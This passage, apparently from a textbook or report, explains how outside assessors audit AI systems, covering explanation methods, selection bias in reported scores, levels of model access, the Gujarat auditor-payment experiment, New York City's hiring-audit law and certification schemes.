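If the assessor produces the explanations herself, the lender can no longer choose the method or the reference group. Bordt and colleagues would reply that she should test the model's decisions directly, using tests she has designed. They accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, so the two approaches are closer than they sound. They care about who designs and runs the tests.

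Simple tests can also miss things that an explanation method would find. Suppose the assessor takes applicants with neither trait and changes one detail at a time. Neither lowering their income nor raising their card use changes the output of the woman's model, so the model seems to ignore both. A Shapley calculation on a refused applicant would identify both, because it tests the inputs in combination.

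An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's prediction for every set of inputs. The number of sets doubles with each added input, and 90 inputs have about 10²⁷ sets, so software has to estimate each input's share of the prediction from a sample. The assessor also needs enough access to query the model freely, staff who understand the method's assumptions, and some assurance that the model she queries is the one in use. A bank supervisor can arrange this more easily than a consumer group.

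### Looking for faults

The last reply is to treat an explanation as a lead to test. Suppose a chart suggests that a lender's model penalises people from one district. The assessor can take 1,000 applications, change only the district and see whether the scores move. If they do, the model uses the district, even if the chart was poor. If they don't, the chart may have raised a false alarm, as SHAP did with lifting ability, and the assessor has lost a few hours on the test.

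A chart that shows no effect of district is much weaker evidence. If the assessor compares the refused woman with a group whose members all have high card use but not low incomes, the formula gives income all 6 points and card use none, although her risk would have been 2% with lower card use. A share of zero can mean that the model ignores an input, or that everyone in the reference group has the same value. Averaging can also hide an effect, as it did with the hour of the day. To prove that a fault is absent, the assessor would have to rule out all these possibilities for every input and combination of inputs. Assessors of frontier models face the same problem with written reasoning.

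A clean result still counts for something if the method would probably have found the fault. The assessor can estimate this by planting faults in test models and counting how many the method detects. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a lender's model uses some proxy for ethnicity, and the method detects 90% of planted proxies and raises false alarms on 10% of clean models. After a clean result, the chance of a proxy is

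0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

If the method detected only half of the planted proxies, the chance would still be about 19%. Both figures apply only to proxies like the ones she planted, and a lender's model may contain one she did not think of.

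## How outside assessment differs from a developer's own verification

*Developer's verification* means the checks a developer runs to show that its system meets its own specification. Developers also look for faults in their systems, which they usually know better than any outsider. An outside assessor may run some of the same tests, but has to decide whether people should rely on the system for a particular use.

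Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and requires it to predict correctly whether past hires passed their probation in at least 92% of cases. If the software meets that target, it passes the company's verification. An outside assessor could accept the figure and still object to the software, because managers decide who passes probation, and software that accurately predicts an unfair manager's decisions will repeat them.

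### Six points of comparison

| | Developer's verification | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system meet our specification? | Is the system acceptable for this use? |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer's engineers | The assessor, or whoever wrote the law or standard she applies |
| What the examiner can see | Everything the company has | Whatever the law or a contract lets her see |
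| Burden of proof | Often on the engineer who wants to delay a release | On the developer before approval; usually on the assessor once the system is in use |
| Who pays | The developer | The public, the developer or a shared fund |
| What follows from failure | The developer fixes the system or relaxes the specification | Refusal, conditions, fines or withdrawal, if the assessor has such powers |

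The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody knows how the ranking software treats people returning from parental leave, a developer with a release date to meet may well release it anyway. The FDA or the ECB can withhold permission until a company fills a similar gap. In the EU, nobody outside the company can withhold permission for ranking software, because the provider itself does the assessment before sale.

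A developer's engineers can run verification every day, while the design is still easy to change. But Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who tend not to regard them as credible or independent.

### Why fresh data matter

Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the ranking software and tests them all on the same 400 past hires. Each version is truly 90% accurate, so none of them meets the 92% requirement. But a score on 400 cases depends partly on luck. Its standard error is

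√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points

If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard errors above the true figure, or roughly 93%. The chance that at least one version reaches 92% is nearly 90%. The developer can truthfully report that its chosen version scored 93% and passed. On 400 fresh cases, the same version would score about 90% and have about a 10% chance of passing.

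In practice the gap is usually smaller, because versions trained on the same data tend to fail on the same people. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the gap halves, and the best version would score about 91.4%.

A careful developer can avoid the problem by setting some data aside until it has chosen a version. An outside assessor who sees only a score of 93% can't tell whether the developer did this, or whether it tried one version or 20. She should ask, and preferably test the software on data the developer has never seen, with a limit on the number of attempts. If the developer can submit all 20 versions and learn each score, her data will soon be no better for testing than the developer's.

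Testing the software on new data corrects only for results that were due to luck. If the new cases come from the same unfair managers as the old ones, the software will look just as good on them.

### What each level of access allows

How much an outside assessor can check depends on her access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, she can only send inputs and look at the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. *White-box* access lets her inspect the whole model, including its parameters, and train it further. *Outside-the-box* access gives her information about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data and internal test results.

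| Access | What the assessor can do | Criteria she can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Querying only | Run her own test cases; change one detail at a time; try attacks by hand | Accuracy and gaps between groups, if she knows the true outcomes; robustness in the conditions she tries |
| Partial internals | Measure how close the model came to a different output; use this to guide attacks | The same criteria, more precisely; some weaknesses in security |
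| Full internals | Calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure; retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities; study its internal activity | Robustness and security against a determined attacker; dangerous capabilities; part of the reason for an output |
| Documents and staff | Examine the data, design choices and earlier tests; ask who approved what | Data quality, soundness of the method, accountability, arrangements for human oversight |

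Querying is the weakest form of access to the model itself, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system. A design file, by contrast, may describe a version that the company no longer sells.

The main weakness of querying is that the assessor has to guess where to look. With full access, she can compute *gradients*, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause failures. Casper and colleagues also give an example in which access to a model's internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an assessor worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. By querying it, she can collect examples in which it gives untailored answers. If she also finds no sign in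 the model's internal activity of whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views, she has a stronger reason to think the chatbot won't tailor its answers, though her tool may have missed the information.

Access to documents and staff is separate from access to a system's internals, rather than a level above it. An assessor with every parameter of the ranking software would still not know that "success" in the training data meant passing probation. She could learn this from the documents, but she could not run any tests with documents alone. For most criteria, she needs some of both kinds of access.

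#### Terms, time and trust

Papers define terms such as "grey-box access" differently, so anyone negotiating access should list exactly what it includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count some further training of the model as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues do not. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers incident investigations, a grey-box investigator has logs and instructions from the system in use but no access to the model's internals. The paper's typical grey-box investigator is a business that uses another company's model, while a regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with black-box access.

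Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from access to the model. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. An assessor with four days of full access may therefore learn less than one with two months of query-only access.

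In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits, based partly on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

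Developers have reason to limit access, since a leak could help competitors or criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors run their tests on the developer's servers, so that they never hold a copy of the model, or having them work on site as nuclear inspectors do. They add that a developer's employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than its auditors.

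### Who chooses the explanation

A developer that can choose the best of 20 versions can also choose the best of several explanations. Suppose the ranking software uses a proxy for ethnicity, and each of five reasonable explanation methods has an 80% chance of revealing it. If the assessor picks one method and runs it herself, she has a 20% chance of missing the proxy. If the developer runs all five and shows her the most reassuring chart, the chance that at least one chart hides the proxy is

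1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose the assessor initially thought there was a 30% chance of such a proxy. Ignoring false alarms, a clean chart from her own method lowers that to about 8%, while a clean chart from the developer lowers it only to about 22%. These figures assume that the methods fail independently, and the difference is smaller if they tend to miss the same things. She usually can't know how many charts the developer threw away. A chart that makes the developer look bad is good evidence even if the developer produced it, because the developer had a reason to leave it out.

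Bordt and colleagues stress that developers and regulators have different interests. A chart that helps a developer's engineers find a fault can therefore be weak evidence when the company submits it to a regulator.

An assessor who can query the model can produce her own counterfactuals and many feature attributions. With full access, she can also use gradient-based methods. If she has only documents, she must rely on the explanations the developer included. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator unwilling to leave developers any discretion over explanations would have to ban opaque models.

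### Why the division is not sharp

Many outside assessments rely on the developer's own tests. FDA reviewers mostly judge studies that the manufacturer ran, and a notified body under the AI Act starts from the provider's documents. Some internal verification, meanwhile, is fairly independent, since a bank's own validators must not have built the model they examine. Asking about each of the six points separately is therefore better than asking whether an assessment is "external".

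Outsiders may also need the developer's help. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, because most of the expertise in getting such models to perform at their best is inside AI companies. But auditors who share their plans give the company a chance to prepare for the tests, and they lose some control over the tests if they accept its help.

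Skilled assessors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. These evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, so they may hesitate to publish damaging findings. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can look for a lenient one, and Casper and colleagues warn that this could make audits steadily less rigorous.

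*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no single group sees everything. Internal teams have the deepest access, but users and outside researchers often notice behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests. That is a good reason to have both internal and outside checks, but having both doesn't solve the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they examine.

### An experiment on paying auditors

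The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some audits cost less than taking the measurements would have.

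*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state regulator. Half the plants kept the existing audit system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

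Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing more honest auditors. The plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. It may also be easier to check a pollution reading than an AI audit. A second auditor with access could run the ranking software on the same applications, but the two auditors might reasonably disagree about which measure of fairness to use. Even so, the experiment suggests that certifying and rotating auditors is not enough if the companies they examine still choose and pay them.

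### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires audits of software much like the ranking tool. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Since July 2023, employers that use such software to hire or promote people have had to commission an audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

For each group, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 without breaking it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

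Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers software only if it carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers could use the same product, and only one of them would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software.

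The published audits are often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits that lacked the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Impact ratios that could be below 0.8, if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question | 70% |
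| The same, if the missing applicants resembled the others | 28% |

Missing data can make a ratio almost meaningless. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example without giving their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2. Neither extreme is likely, but a published figure of 0.8 doesn't show how wide the range is. Some auditors also used invented data, which can't show how the software treats people. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

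The city missed many of these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the city's enforcement that New York State's comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. The city's helpline misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls. City officials had not consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether employers had broken the law. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but as of mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

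These audits are independent in that the auditor did not build the software. But the city's rules set the main test, the employer chooses the auditor, and no one is required to change anything after a bad result. *Null Compliance* adds that neither the employer nor the auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's system or training data, so an auditor may find a gap between groups without being able to find its cause.

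### Independent certification

Some researchers want independent bodies to certify AI systems or audit their developers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) argues that careful developers get little reward because buyers can't distinguish their products from those of competitors who merely claim to be careful. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad used cars. Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% expected firms that take responsible AI more seriously to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject.

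Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certifying a system's outcomes in real use, including its benefits, as well as the developer's procedures. For the ranking software, this might mean checking whether employers hire better people and treat groups more fairly than before. That is much closer to what employers and applicants want to know than a list of completed procedures. But a certifier might need a year or more to see how the new hires perform, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a frontier system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

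Certificates are easiest to compare if certifiers give every product the same tests, but developers can train their systems to pass tests they know in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria. A certifier could perhaps publish the criteria and keep changing the test cases.

The certifiers would need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research. The paper discusses paying auditors through insurers or a regulator-run fund, but does not recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence on which works best. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to try the fund first.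 If developers can choose among competing certifiers, a certificate may be no more informative than a New York bias audit.

### Multidisciplinary assessment

Z-Inspection is a method in which specialists from different fields assess an AI system together. For the software that detects collapsed lungs, a panel might include radiologists, engineers, lawyers and ethicists. They examine how the system would affect everyone involved, and record conflicts between values instead of reducing them to a checklist. A radiologist might point out that most patients in the test data already had chest drains, and a patient might ask who is responsible if the software misses something and the doctor agrees with it.

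*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) recommends such assessments as preparation for the AI Act. It warns that without them, companies may treat compliance as box-ticking and produce paperwork without finding harms. It also warns that a panel without patients, nurses or marginalised groups may reflect only the views of institutional experts.

The method is suited to judging whether a system is acceptable for a given use, which an accuracy score cannot establish, but evidence for its benefits is limited. Brodersen and colleagues, who write on behalf of the Z-Inspection Initiative, cite research in which assessments improved systems, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence about long-term performance or public trust in real clinical use. Two panels might also reach different conclusions about the same software. Brodersen and colleagues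 recommend that organisations begin with internal assessments, so a developer could choose its own panel.

A panel would probably be most useful before a certifier starts work, when it could help decide which outcomes to measure and for which patients. Hospitals could test whether panels help by sending a random half of their planned AI tools to a panel, then comparing how many serious faults staff find in each half during the first year of use.
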